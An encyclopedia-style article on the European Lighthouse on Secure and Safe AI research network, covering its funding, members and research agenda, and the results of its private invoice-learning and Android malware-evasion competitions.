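# The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA)

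## What ELSA is, who pays for it and what it set out to do

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) is a network of universities, research institutes and companies that work on the security and safety of machine learning. The European Union paid for most of it through Horizon Europe, its main research funding programme, under grant agreement 101070617. ELSA began on 1 September 2022 with 26 members in eight countries, and its funding ran to 31 August 2026. Its coordinator was Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a research institute in Saarbrücken, Germany.

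Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, which gives them weaknesses that ordinary software doesn't have. An attacker can change a few pixels so that a model misclassifies an image, add bad examples to its training data, or extract private details from the trained model. Even without an attacker, a model that drives a car can fail when the weather changes or the car enters a new city. ELSA's members study these failures and the defences against them, along with the legal and practical question of how people can keep control of systems they don't fully understand.

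### A network on top of a network

ELSA is what the EU calls a network of excellence, a project that links existing research groups around a shared agenda instead of building a new institute. These networks respond to a worry that Europe's many good AI groups are scattered across different countries and repeat each other's work. ELSA answered a call for proposals, listed on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, for networks in which researchers would "progress faster in joined efforts rather than working in silos". The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* puts the total investment in these networks at over €100 million, spread over more than 1,000 researchers. Engel (2025), in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*, counts nine such networks, including ELSA.

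ELSA grew out of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a research network dating from 2018. ELLIS already had research programmes, local research units, and a programme for doctoral students and postdocs. ELSA adopted all three, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022), so it could start with a working community. The applicants' project description on CORDIS cites over 100 organisations and more than 337 ELLIS fellows and scholars. ELLIS's *ELISE* describes an earlier EU network that also grew out of ELLIS and ended in August 2024.

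### The founders and their money

Twelve of the 26 founders are universities: Helsinki, Oxford, Lancaster, Birmingham, Cagliari, Genoa, Milan, Modena and Reggio Emilia, the Polytechnic University of Turin, KTH in Stockholm, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. Eight are research institutes or umbrella bodies: CISPA, Germany's Max Planck Society, the French computing institute Inria, the Italian Institute of Technology, the Italian inter-university consortium CINI, the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona, the Alan Turing Institute in London and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). The six companies are the chipmaker NVIDIA, the defence group Leonardo, the AI lab of the car-parts maker Valeo, the robot builder PAL Robotics, the invoice-software firm Yooz and the security firm Pluribus One.

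When ELLIS announced the project in August 2022, it put the budget at about €7.5 million from the EU and a further €2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The exact EU figure is €7,434,059, and Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, an entry in Finland's public research database, breaks it down by member. CISPA receives €3,430,875, or 46% of the total. The Computer Vision Center receives the next largest amount, €532,291, and the smallest amounts, €75,000 each, go to Yooz and the Polytechnic University of Turin. The entry lists no EU funding for the seven British and Swiss partners, presumably because the €2.5 million covers them.

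The budget split doesn't include a reason for CISPA's large share, but CISPA probably passes some of the money on, because ELSA pays grants to small firms and travel costs for researchers, and someone has to hold that budget. Ten million euros among 26 members averages only about €385,000 each over the whole project, enough for a researcher or two. Most members had to bring their own staff and laboratories, which is how a network of excellence is supposed to work.

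### Why the research agenda starts with the attacker

All these groups are meant to share a plan, which they set out in ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), a 52-page Strategic Research Agenda edited by Fritz and four colleagues. Its central argument starts from the difference between bad luck and malice.

Most machine learning trains a model f to do well on average, by keeping the expected loss E[ℓ(f(x), y)] small. Here x is an input, y is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. A malware filter that errs on 1% of files does well by this measure, but people who write malware change a file until the filter gets it wrong. The measure that matters against them is the expected worst-case loss, E[max ℓ(f(x′), y)], where the maximum is taken over every x′ that the attacker could make from x.

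ELSA rejects blocking known attacks one by one as a long-term strategy for limiting the worst case, because it leads to an arms race between attackers and defenders. Since "any of such solutions might be broken in the future", a promise that a system is trustworthy would last only until the next attack.

The alternative is to begin with a threat model, an explicit statement of what an attacker knows and can do. In the formula above, the threat model fixes the set of possible x′, and the worst case has no definite value until that set is specified. Researchers can then sometimes reach a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the system keeps a property under every attack the threat model allows, including attacks no one has devised yet.

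Methods of this sort already existed when ELSA wrote the agenda. Certified robustness proves that no change to an input within a stated bound alters the model's output. Byzantine-resilient training lets many parties train a model together even if up to a certain number of them send arbitrary values. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one protected unit of data, such as a person's record, even if an attacker later gains other information or develops new attacks.

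In an empirical test, researchers run particular attacks or data against a system and measure what happens. They may find a weakness, but they can't show that there are no others.

#### What the guarantees don't cover

ELSA is fairly open about the limits of certification. A guarantee holds only within its threat model, which may be unrealistic. For example, most certification methods for images cover small numerical changes to the pixels. On the road, low sun, a dirty lens or snow are more likely, and these are much harder to define mathematically as a set of possible inputs. Certification also often fails to scale to large networks, which tend to be the systems people most want to certify.

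Where no proof is available, the agenda's next best option is extensive and systematic testing. But nobody can test every traffic situation, and empirical evaluations usually overestimate how robust a model is. An attack may fail because the defence is good or because the search for an attack got stuck, sometimes without any visible sign. ELSA's researchers have built debugging tools to catch such cases. They also recommend treating the model like any other unreliable part, by adding redundancy, monitoring the whole system and planning for recovery from unforeseen attacks.

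Proofs don't end the arms race entirely, because an attacker who can't beat a proof can still look for attacks that violate its assumptions. ELSA largely accepts this when it calls for continued work on practical attacks alongside the proofs. Proofs still help, because written assumptions can be criticised before deployment and attacks within the threat model are ruled out permanently. The arms-race argument is strongest where the attacker's options can be defined precisely in mathematical terms. It is weakest for human oversight, where it's hard to say what the theorem would be.

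The other limit is that improving one desirable property can weaken another. With a finite amount of training data, it may be impossible to have a very accurate model that also carries a strong guarantee of robustness or privacy. Differential privacy, for example, usually works by adding noise during training, which reduces accuracy. The agenda gives the example of household robots that learn together from cameras in private homes. They need privacy protection, but the noise it adds can make their movements worse, which is a safety problem when a robot is next to a person. Engineers therefore can't simply combine a privacy tool with a safety tool.

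Robustness can also conflict with fairness, and privacy with both fairness and transparency. In the agenda's chapter on general principles, ELSA states that many of these properties cannot hold together in a useful model, but in the chapter on robustness it describes the theoretical relations among them as still unclear. The second view is safer, because the agenda's evidence consists of particular studies that found a conflict, and a conflict in one method doesn't prove that every method will have it.

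### Three grand challenges and six use cases

ELSA divides its research into three grand challenges. According to CISPA's *Successful second ELSA General Assembly in Bowness-on-Windermere* (2024), Battista Biggio of Cagliari leads the one on technical robustness and safety, Antti Honkela of Helsinki leads robust private collaborative learning, and Plamen Angelov of Lancaster leads human agency and oversight. All three also edited the agenda.

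Six use cases span the challenges. ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?* lists one academic and one industrial lead for each. The agenda assigns robotics to two challenges.

| Use case | Grand challenge | Academic lead | Industrial lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | Robustness and safety | Max Planck Society | Valeo |
| Cybersecurity | Robustness and safety | CINI | Pluribus One |
| Health | Private collaborative learning | EMBL | NVIDIA |
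| Document intelligence | Private collaborative learning | Computer Vision Center | Yooz |
| Robotics | Private collaborative learning; oversight | KTH | PAL Robotics |
| Multimedia | Human agency and oversight | University of Modena and Reggio Emilia | Leonardo |

The industrial partners' role is to supply real problems. Yooz processes invoices, and the document use case is about learning from invoices without leaking their contents. Pluribus One is a security company, and its use case is malware on Android phones. Ties between the industrial partners and the researchers are sometimes close. *Successful year for ELSA network* (Theobald, 2024) mentions that Biggio co-founded Pluribus One.

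The agenda also has a chapter on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which became a mass product only after ELSA started.

### How the grant turns into work

Most of the money goes to the members' own research groups. Doctoral students join mainly through the ELLIS programme, which had 1,500 applicants, over a third of them in ELSA's subjects, according to Angelov's April 2026 slide presentation, *ELSA*. A mobility fund pays for research travel for researchers at all stages, from doctoral students upwards. Members have also advised the EU's AI Office on implementing the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

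The ELSA Benchmarks platform, a website that has been running since June 2023, ties the use cases together. For each use case, it offers data and a way of scoring results. Anyone who registers can download the data, build a method and submit it to a competition. Everyone uses the same data and scoring so that claims of progress can be compared. According to the consortium's first progress report, CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, all six use cases had data and metrics on the platform by February 2024, but ELSA had organised only one competition.

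Companies outside the network could join through two industry calls. The winners received €60,000 each and worked with ELSA researchers for six months. The published numbers of winners seem inconsistent. The first call, in 2023, offered places to the "best 6" applicants, according to Lancaster University's *ELSA Industry Call*. In January 2024 Theobald reported that a panel had chosen six start-ups, to be named later, and the progress report on CORDIS also gives six. The second call produced seven winners, which should make thirteen in total, but Engel counted twelve in June 2025.

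The correct figure is twelve, because the first call ended with five firms. CISPA's *The winners of the first ELSA Industry Call have been announced* (2024) names them as Algomo, Oasys Now, OttCT, QuantPi and Sarus. CISPA also reported that only these five presented their results to the network that September. One of the original six must therefore have dropped out or lost its place between January and July 2024, and ELSA has not explained why. The number of applications to the first call remains unresolved, because the progress report gives 81 and CISPA gives more than 200.

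Among the funded firms, Sarus sells software that lets analysts work on sensitive data under differential privacy, QuantPi planned to work on AI-based malware detection, and OttCT wanted help against people who might poison the social media data it uses to detect cryptocurrency fraud. *Winners announced* (Engel, 2025) lists the seven firms of the second call, four in health, two in construction and one in field robotics. The two calls together cost €720,000, almost a tenth of the EU grant.

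The consortium reported more than 120 open-access publications by February 2024, 18 months into the project. In June 2025, Engel reported over 220 papers that acknowledge ELSA. Ten months later, Angelov reported "more than 200", with 80% of them at top-tier venues. Angelov's figure is lower than Engel's, so it must be a round minimum rather than a new count.

All of these numbers come from ELSA or its coordinator, CISPA, and need to be read with some care. A paper that acknowledges ELSA may also acknowledge several other grants. Many of these groups belonged to ELLIS before 2022 and already published a great deal. Each received little money from ELSA, so a good part of the 200 papers would surely exist without it. Nobody has tried to measure how large a part.

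### The extra year, and after

ELSA initially had funding for three years. In its progress report on the period to February 2024, the consortium asked for at least one more year, and in June 2025 Engel announced that the Commission had agreed to a twelve-month extension. Engel did not mention any additional money in the notice.

*15 research institutions and universities join ELSA* (Engel, 2025) lists fifteen new members from eleven ELLIS units, including the Czech Technical University in Prague, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, the University of Freiburg and the Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv. None is a company. Six countries are new to the network: Austria, Czechia, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Ukraine. The founders and new members total 41, although ELLIS Freiburg describes ELSA as having 47 "network partners", a looser term that may include others.

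The members planned to hold their final general assembly in Saarbrücken from 5 to 7 May 2026, according to ELLIS's *Final ELSA General Assembly*. The grant ran out at the end of August, and little has been published since. In December 2025, CORDIS still had only a progress report for the first 18 months, and neither a second report nor a final one seems to have appeared by December 2026.

The agenda also appears not to have been updated since version 1.0, dated 31 August 2023. ELSA (2023) promised constant updates in its archive record, and Angelov's slides list an update planned for 2025. The delay hardly matters for the chapters on threat models and trade-offs, whose arguments age slowly. It matters more for the chapter on language models, which covers GPT-4 and Bing Chat, because that field changes a lot in three years.

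ELSA has no clear successor. In April 2026 Angelov listed several related projects and bids: ELLIOT, an EU project on large general-purpose models that handle several kinds of data; ELLE, a proposal to the EU's Marie Curie programme for researchers' careers, then under negotiation; another Horizon Europe bid under review; and an application to the German research ministry in preparation. These may well keep many of the same people working together, but none of them obviously takes over ELSA's agenda. In September 2026, after the funding had ended, ELLIS Freiburg still invited researchers to register on the benchmark platform, download the data and submit their methods, but ELSA has apparently not announced who will maintain the platform.

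## Learning from private invoices

ELSA's first competition, in 2023, was about reading invoices. A business that receives thousands of them wants software to find the sender, the amount due and the account to pay. One general method is document visual question answering, in which a model receives an image of a page and a question in ordinary language and writes the answer. Training a good model takes more invoices than most businesses have. Businesses can't simply pool their invoices, because they contain names, bank details and prices.

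Five ELSA members (the Computer Vision Center, Helsinki, CISPA, Inria and Yooz) organised a competition on this problem at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine learning conference. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* (Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and results. The organisers and the leading teams wrote it together, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025.

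### The data and the model

The dataset, PFL-DocVQA, has 336,842 question-answer pairs about 37,669 documents from 6,574 providers, the companies that issue the invoices. Tito, Nguyen and colleagues explain how they built it in *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* (2023). The invoices are real and come from public archives, such as the files that American broadcasters must disclose. Anyone can therefore download them, although the competition treated them as private.

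The organisers divided about 221,000 of the questions among ten simulated clients, each representing a business that receives invoices. Each client had between 400 and 429 providers, and no two clients shared a provider. The test set mixes invoices from these providers with invoices from 977 others, to check whether a model can read layouts it hasn't seen.

Every team started from the same model, Visual T5, which has about 250 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its input is the question, the page image and the text that character-recognition software extracted from the page. The score is ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity), which gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, divides by the length of the longer of the two, and subtracts the result from 1. Answering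 "WMTV" when the provider is "WMTW" scores 0.75.

The model scored 0.4458 before training on invoices and 0.9091 after training on all the clients' invoices in one place, with no privacy protection.

### Why keeping the invoices at home isn't enough

Federated learning lets data holders train a model together without handing over their data. In the competition's baseline, the organisers' own simple solution, each round went as follows:

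1. A central server sends the current model to two of the ten clients.
2. Each of the two trains its copy on its own invoices.
3. Each sends back an update, meaning the change in its parameters.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

Invoices stay with their owners, but the training updates depend on them. If the correct answer on a page is a company's name, training shifts the parameters to make the model more likely to give that name, and someone who sees the shift can try to infer the name from it. Gradient inversion attacks reconstruct training data from updates, while membership inference attacks only try to determine whether the training data included a particular record or a particular company's records.

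The finished model can also reveal information from its training data. Tito and colleagues tested a model trained on pooled invoices without privacy protection. They blurred the provider's name on each test page, deleted it from the text and asked the model for it. The model gave the right name on 3.55% of pages from providers in its training data, against 0.17% for other providers. The 0.17% probably came from clues the researchers had missed, such as a web address. The model gave the right email address 13% of the time for providers in its training data, though on only 133 documents. It also gave the tax number of Airborne Express, a company in the training data, 280 times when asked for tax numbers on invoices that showed none.

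Other document models have the same weakness. Dentan, Paran and Shabou perfectly recovered up to 4.1% of the fields in training documents, including some invoice amounts (*Reconstructing training data from document understanding models*). Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues extracted personal details that appeared only once in the training data (*Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, 2024).

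### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits this kind of leakage by making the training procedure random. Let M be the training procedure, and let E and E′ be two training sets that differ only in one protected unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(E) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(E′) ∈ O] + δ.

The competition set δ at 10⁻⁵, a small allowance for outcomes that break the main bound. Ignoring δ, ε = 1 means no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a provider's data as without it. At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981.

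An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a certain company was in the training data can be at most 73% sure after seeing the model if ε = 1, 98% sure if ε = 4, and 99.97% sure if ε = 8. Tobaben and colleagues call ε = 1 strong and ε = 8 reasonable. "Reasonable" is generous based on the proof alone, since it allows near certainty at ε = 8. Real attacks usually do much worse than the bound, so ε = 8 may still protect people well, but the evidence for that is empirical.

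#### Why the unit is the provider

The organisers let E and E′ differ in all the documents of one provider, rather than in a single document, as is usual. One provider in the dataset has 2,283 invoices, about half of its client's documents. Removing one leaves 2,282 with the same name, logo and account number, so a guarantee about single documents could hold even if the model revealed the provider's identity.

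This is the right choice for invoices, but it makes training harder because the procedure has to hide a provider's entire contribution. It also relies on each provider belonging to a single client. A real electricity company bills thousands of businesses, so its invoices would influence the model through many clients at once. Tobaben and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider this case, which is a big omission for actual invoice processing. Handling it would require a way to detect shared providers and a more advanced privacy analysis.

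The same choice arises in ELSA's health use case. Hospitals often can't pool their records either, and the natural unit to protect would be the patient.

#### Clipping and noise

To get the guarantee, a client trains a separate copy of the model on each selected provider's invoices, which gives one update Δ per provider. It then clips each update, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit C:

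Δ̂ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/C).

The client sums the clipped updates, adds random noise in proportion to C, and sends the result to the server. Clipping limits how much any one provider can change the model, so the organisers can calculate how much noise is enough to hide that provider's effect. Without this limit, no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide the effect of an unusual provider.

Random selection also helps, because an attacker doesn't know who took part in a round. The baseline picked two of the ten clients and 50 providers from each, so a provider's chance of being picked in any round was at most 0.2 × 50/400, or 2.5%.

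Every round still uses up some privacy. After T rounds the total is

ε = min over α of [T·ξ(α) + log((α − 1)/α) − (log δ + log α)/(α − 1)].

Here ξ(α) is the privacy loss from one round, which falls with more noise and rises with the chance of selection. The parameter α comes from the proof technique, not the invoices, and one picks whichever value gives the smallest ε. In practice the teams fixed ε and T first, then calculated the noise they needed.

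The threat model is a passive attacker who sees the shared model after every round but doesn't tamper with it. Each client adds only part of the noise needed for privacy, so a server that inspected the clients' updates one by one would see less noise than the proof requires. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, could prevent this.

### Track 1: sending less data

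The competition's first track had no privacy requirement. The winner was the entry that sent the fewest bytes while scoring no more than 5% below the baseline on the validation data. The baseline sent 44.65 GB and scored 0.8873 on the test data.

Aashiq Muhamed, Kevin Kuo and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University won with 0.38 GB and a score of 0.8566. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's large matrices unchanged and trains small additions to them. A matrix W in Visual T5's language component has 589,824 entries (768 × 768). LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 768 × 6 and A is 6 × 768, and trains only the 9,216 entries of A and B.

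The team did this for 72 matrices, which makes about 660,000 trainable parameters. It also trained 2.75 million parameters in the parts that handle page layout and images. The total of 3.4 million is 1.37% of the model. At four bytes each, one message takes 13.7 MB, and the whole training run takes

13.7 MB × 2 clients × 7 rounds × 2 directions ≈ 384 MB.

The 99% figure slightly overstates the saving, because the baseline ran for ten rounds but had already passed the threshold after four, having sent about 18 GB. The winners still cut traffic by a factor of almost 50 compared with that amount. They also reduced the total further, to 7.7 MB, by using one client per round, longer local training, two rounds and about 4.5 bits per parameter instead of 32. The test score rose slightly to 0.8673.

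Their most awkward finding is that collaboration improved the model only slightly. Training on a single client's invoices for 16 passes gave a validation score of up to 0.8345, above the threshold and only about 0.03 below the federated baseline. Businesses with far fewer invoices might gain more from working together, but this dataset doesn't show that.

The runners-up, from the Japanese telecoms company NTT and the Institute of Science Tokyo, used an optimisation method that needs fewer rounds. They sent 10.01 GB and scored 0.8891, the best score without privacy in the competition.

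### Track 2: the price of privacy

The second track required differential privacy at ε = 1, 4 and 8, and the highest score won. Ragul N and Rintu Kutum of Ashoka University in India came first, and a team from NTT came second. The table also includes two results that Tito and colleagues obtained outside the competition.

| Private training | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition baseline | 0.4832 | 0.5024 | 0.5132 |
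| NTT (second place) | 0.5724 | 0.6018 | 0.6033 |
| Ragul N and Kutum (winners) | 0.5854 | 0.6121 | 0.6225 |
| Tito and colleagues, federated | 0.5747 | 0.6191 | 0.6581 |
| Tito and colleagues, pooled data | 0.6152 | 0.6692 | 0.6719 |

The winners also used LoRA, but to reduce the effect of noise. Training adds noise to every trainable parameter separately, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of their number, while the length of the clipped update never exceeds C. Cutting 250 million trainable parameters to 3.4 million, as in the first track, would shrink the noise by a factor of about 8.6 relative to that limit. LoRA also made messages smaller, so the winners could run 30 rounds instead of the baseline's five without sending more data.

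Privacy protection still lowered scores substantially. The winners were 0.27 below the best non-private score at ε = 8 and 0.30 below it at ε = 1. The model scored 0.4458 before training on any invoices, so training added about 0.44 without privacy, but only 0.18 at ε = 8 and 0.14 at ε = 1. Even the federated model that scored 0.6581 gave exactly the right answer only 58.6% of the time, so people would still need to check its answers by hand before paying invoices.

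Federated learning accounts for almost none of this drop in score. Without privacy protection, moving from pooled to federated training lowered the score only from 0.9091 to 0.8873. With privacy protection at ε = 8, even pooled training scored only 0.6719.

The winners' lead of about ten points over the baseline is also limited evidence for LoRA, because careful tuning seems to matter about as much as the choice of method. The organisers had aimed for a reasonable baseline, not the best one. Tito and colleagues beat the winners at ε = 4 and ε = 8 without LoRA by using the organisers' own method with different settings. After the deadline, NTT's team raised its validation score at ε = 1 to 0.5918 by replacing its optimiser with a simpler one. The old optimiser had produced long updates that lost information in clipping.

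### Checking the guarantees

A good score counted in this track only if the training was actually private. Entries closed on 27 October 2023, and teams had until 1 November to submit a written privacy proof (ELSA, 2023). Several organisers separately read each proof, method description and program. Most proofs followed from the baseline's, so the organisers concentrated on where the code differed and on the parts where a small mistake can void the privacy guarantee, such as clipping, noise and the calculation of ε.

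Tobaben and colleagues checked the code by reading it, without rerunning the training or using automated tests. They considered this sufficient for so few entries but admit that it wouldn't scale. Automated audits can catch errors by attacking a model and comparing the leakage with the claimed ε, although passing an audit doesn't prove that the training is private.

By 31 May 2024 the platform had 382 registrations from 21 countries and 494 downloads, but only 13 submissions to the first track and six to the second. Few people know document analysis, federated learning and differential privacy well enough to enter, and even the baselines were hard to run on consumer hardware. With so few entries, the winning scores are weak evidence of the best achievable results.

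### The missing attacks

The organisers also ran no privacy attacks on the submitted models. The closest substitute is the tests Tito and colleagues ran on their own models. Federated training with a weak formal guarantee (ε = 8) stopped nearly all the memorisation they could find. Correct recall of hidden provider names fell from 3.55% to 0.15%, and recall of email addresses fell from 13% to zero.

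Their membership attacks are less informative, because attacks that do so poorly against an unprotected model can't show much about the protected one. For providers with more than five test questions, an attacker who already knew some of the training providers guessed membership correctly 61.7% of the time against the unprotected pooled model and 54.1% at ε = 8. A simpler attack's accuracy fell only from 60.3% to 58.5% at ε = 8 and 57.2% at ε = 1. Part of its success probably has nothing to do with membership, since its accuracy hardly changes with the level of privacy.

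Tobaben and colleagues planned to fill the gap by having teams attack models from the competition in a contest at SaTML 2025, a conference on secure machine learning. ELSA appears to have published no results, and it's unclear whether the contest took place. The conference hosted a membership inference contest, described in Vector Institute's *Announcing the Winners of the MIDST Challenge!* (2025), but that contest targeted synthetic tables rather than invoice models.

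A similar exercise on genetic data suggests why the attack round mattered. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, which draws on a 2025 contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, reports that combining several attack signals still revealed some membership leakage at moderate levels of privacy. This is consistent with the mathematics, which permits some leakage at any ε above zero, but it makes it risky to assume that a moderate ε is safe in practice.

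Nobody seems to have published a result from 2025 or 2026 that closes the accuracy gap on these invoices. Starting with a better model may be the easiest way to narrow it. Visual T5 is small and old by current standards, and a newer model that already reads invoices well would have less to learn from private data. This only helps if the public data used to train the newer model contain nothing sensitive.

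A company could also skip training and have a general model look up similar documents as examples each time it answers a question. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) shows that an outsider who can only send queries to such a service may still be able to tell whether a document is among its examples. Differential privacy during training doesn't protect these private documents, because the service uses them after training has finished.

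## Detecting malware that is built to evade detection

People who write malicious apps have a reason to fool the software that checks for them. ELSA's cybersecurity use case deals with this problem on Android phones. ELSA's research agenda lists two weaknesses of malware detectors that use machine learning: they lose accuracy quickly as malware evolves, and even slight deliberate changes can get a malicious app past them.

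The members built a benchmark to measure both and turned it into a competition, which ELSA held at IEEE SaTML in Denmark in April 2025. The invoice organisers had planned their attack round for the same conference.

### From an app to a list of features

The benchmark's standard way of describing an app comes from DREBIN, a detector from 2014. DREBIN inspects an app without running it and collects information from its manifest and its code. The manifest is a file that lists the hardware the app needs, the permissions it requests, its main components and the system messages it responds to. The code shows which sensitive system functions the app calls, which permissions it actually uses and which network addresses it contacts.

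Each distinct item, such as permission to read text messages, becomes a yes/no feature. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) counts 1,461,078 of these features in the training apps. Each app is then a list x with that many entries, each of which is 1 if the app has the item and 0 if it doesn't. Almost all entries are 0.

This method is fast, but it can miss code that an app hides or loads later. Running every app in a test environment would reveal more, but it would take too long when large numbers of apps arrive every day.

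The DREBIN detector learns a weight for each feature. It adds up the weights of the features an app has and flags the app if the total is above a threshold.

### The three tests

Every detector learned from the same 75,000 apps from 2017–2019, nine-tenths of them harmless. The competition then had three tests:

- In the feature-list test, the attacker alters the list rather than the app, changing up to 25, 50 or 100 entries. The attacker knows the features, can query the detector without limit and sees its confidence score each time. Some altered lists may not match any app that could exist.
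- In the working-app test, the attacker changes the app itself, which must still work afterwards. At most 100 features may change, and the attacker knows neither the model nor its features.
- In the drift test, there is no attacker. Detectors face four rounds of 25,000 apps from 2020 to 2022, again nine-tenths harmless.

The feature-list and working-app tests use 1,250 malicious and 5,000 harmless apps, also from 2020–2022. A detector qualifies only if it flags at most 50 (1%) of the harmless apps. Without this limit, a detector could catch all malware by flagging every app.

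### What 100 changes do to a detector

The table shows the share of malicious apps that each detector caught in the feature-list test, with the number out of 1,250 in brackets.

| Detector | Harmless apps flagged | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 49 | 0.7832 (979) | 0.4328 (541) | 0.3384 (423) | 0.1992 (249) |
| SecSVM (baseline) | 22 | 0.7536 (942) | 0.1496 (187) | 0.1064 (133) | 0.0544 (68) |
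| SVM-CB | 41 | 0.7536 (942) | 0.0416 (52) | 0.0328 (41) | 0.0232 (29) |
| C-PCT | 20 | 0.5960 (745) | 0.0456 (57) | 0.0120 (15) | 0.0024 (3) |
| DREBIN (baseline) | 18 | 0.7728 (966) | 0.0048 (6) | 0.0008 (1) | 0.0000 (0) |

DREBIN fell from second-best detector to worst after the attack. Changing 25 entries out of almost 1.5 million hid all but six malicious apps. SecSVM is a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that a few features can't determine the result. This helps, but SecSVM still caught only 68 apps after 100 changes.

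Even when the malware was unmodified, every detector missed more than a fifth of it, probably in part because all the test apps are newer than the training apps.

DeepTrust won easily, detecting 19.92% of the malicious apps, compared with 5.44% for the next-best competitor. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues correctly describe it as up to 266% better, but it still missed 1,001 of the 1,250 malicious apps, or about four in five.

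The competition was also small. The runner-up was the organisers' own baseline, and only two other methods qualified for this test. DeepTrust came within one app of the limit on false alarms, while SecSVM raised less than half the false alarms allowed and might have caught more malware with a lower threshold. This difference can't explain much of the gap in detection, though, because SVM-CB flagged 41 harmless apps and still caught only 29 malicious ones after 100 changes.

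### How DeepTrust works

DeepTrust uses two neural networks with the same design but different training. Both underwent adversarial training, which uses altered feature lists as well as real ones. The stronger network's training used lists with up to 100 changes and reused each batch of apps ten times. The weaker network's training used lists with up to 75 changes and reused each batch twice.

The stronger network also learned from softened labels. Each target was halfway between the true label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) and a simpler model's score, so a malicious app that the simpler model scored 0.6 had a target of 0.8. This discourages overconfidence, which can make a network easier to fool.

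Let f₁ be the stronger network's score and f₂ the weaker one's, both between 0 and 1. DeepTrust decides as follows:

1. If f₁ is at least 0.78, it flags the app.
2. Otherwise, if f₂ is at least 0.5, it flags the app.
3. If f₂ is below 0.5, an anomaly detector that learned from harmless apps determines whether this harmless verdict stands.
4. If the verdict doesn't stand, the stronger network decides after all, and DeepTrust flags the app if f₁ is at least 0.5.

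In DeepTrust's sequence, a score of 0.9 from the stronger network is enough to flag an app. The usual way to combine models is to average their scores. If the other network gave the same app 0.05, the average would be 0.475 and the app would not be flagged.

The sequence seems to help. On its own, the stronger network caught 155 malicious apps after 100 changes and flagged 85 harmless ones, too many to qualify. DeepTrust caught 249 and flagged 49 harmless ones. After 25 changes, the stronger network alone did slightly better, catching 588 malicious apps to DeepTrust's 541.

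Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that the sequence works because the networks represent apps in different ways, but their evidence for this is weaker. In a separate experiment, they combined an ordinary network with one hardened by adversarial training. The pair that differed most caught 501 apps after 25 changes, against 392 for the hardened network alone and 266 for the average of the two. But this sequence also flagged 83 harmless apps, against 53 for the hardened network and 26 for the average, so some of the gain must come from flagging apps more readily.

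They also suggest that the sequence makes the detector's responses unpredictable, which hinders an attacker who searches for a way past it by making one change at a time. If so, the defence may do worse against an attacker who searches differently.

### Working apps

The same worry applies to the working-app test, where DeepTrust's result looks almost too good. It caught 971 of the 1,250 altered apps (0.7768), only eight fewer than before the changes. The best official entry, C-PCT, caught 448 (0.3584), while SecSVM caught 146 and DREBIN 47. DeepTrust wasn't an official competitor in this test, so it isn't ranked. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues give its lead over C-PCT as 117% in their results but 217% in their introduction. The correct figure is 117%, because 0.7768 is 2.17 times 0.3584.

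DeepTrust may be this robust to changes that leave an app working. Such changes are much more limited than changes to a list of the app's features, since removing a feature can break the app. But the result covers only one attack, by someone who knows little about the detector, and two papers from 2026 show that robustness depends heavily on the attack.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) tested a new attack on seven Android malware detectors, not including DeepTrust. The attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average, even though the attacker sees only whether the detector flags an app, not its confidence score. Adversarial training with a strong attack cut the success rate to below 17%, but a detector trained against an older attack was more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The training also gave less protection when the attacker could make kinds of changes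 that weren't included in training.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found that earlier studies had overstated the success of such attacks, because many of the altered apps no longer worked as intended. They also showed that fully working apps can still evade detection. The team includes Battista Biggio, who leads ELSA's robustness challenge.

### Does robustness to attack also help against drift?

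ELSA designed the benchmark partly to test whether detectors that withstand attacks also stay accurate for longer as malware changes. There is a good argument that they might. Malware changes over the years partly because its developers are trying to avoid detection, so this drift is to some extent a slow form of attack.

The drift test gives little support to this idea. Its score combines each detector's F1 scores over the four rounds, where

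F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Here TP is the number of malicious apps caught, FP the number of harmless apps flagged and FN the number of malicious apps missed. Plain DREBIN, which had failed completely under attack, performed best over time, scoring 0.7927 to DeepTrust's 0.7819 and SecSVM's 0.7705. SVM-CB, which reduces the weight of features whose usefulness changes over time, scored about 0.76.

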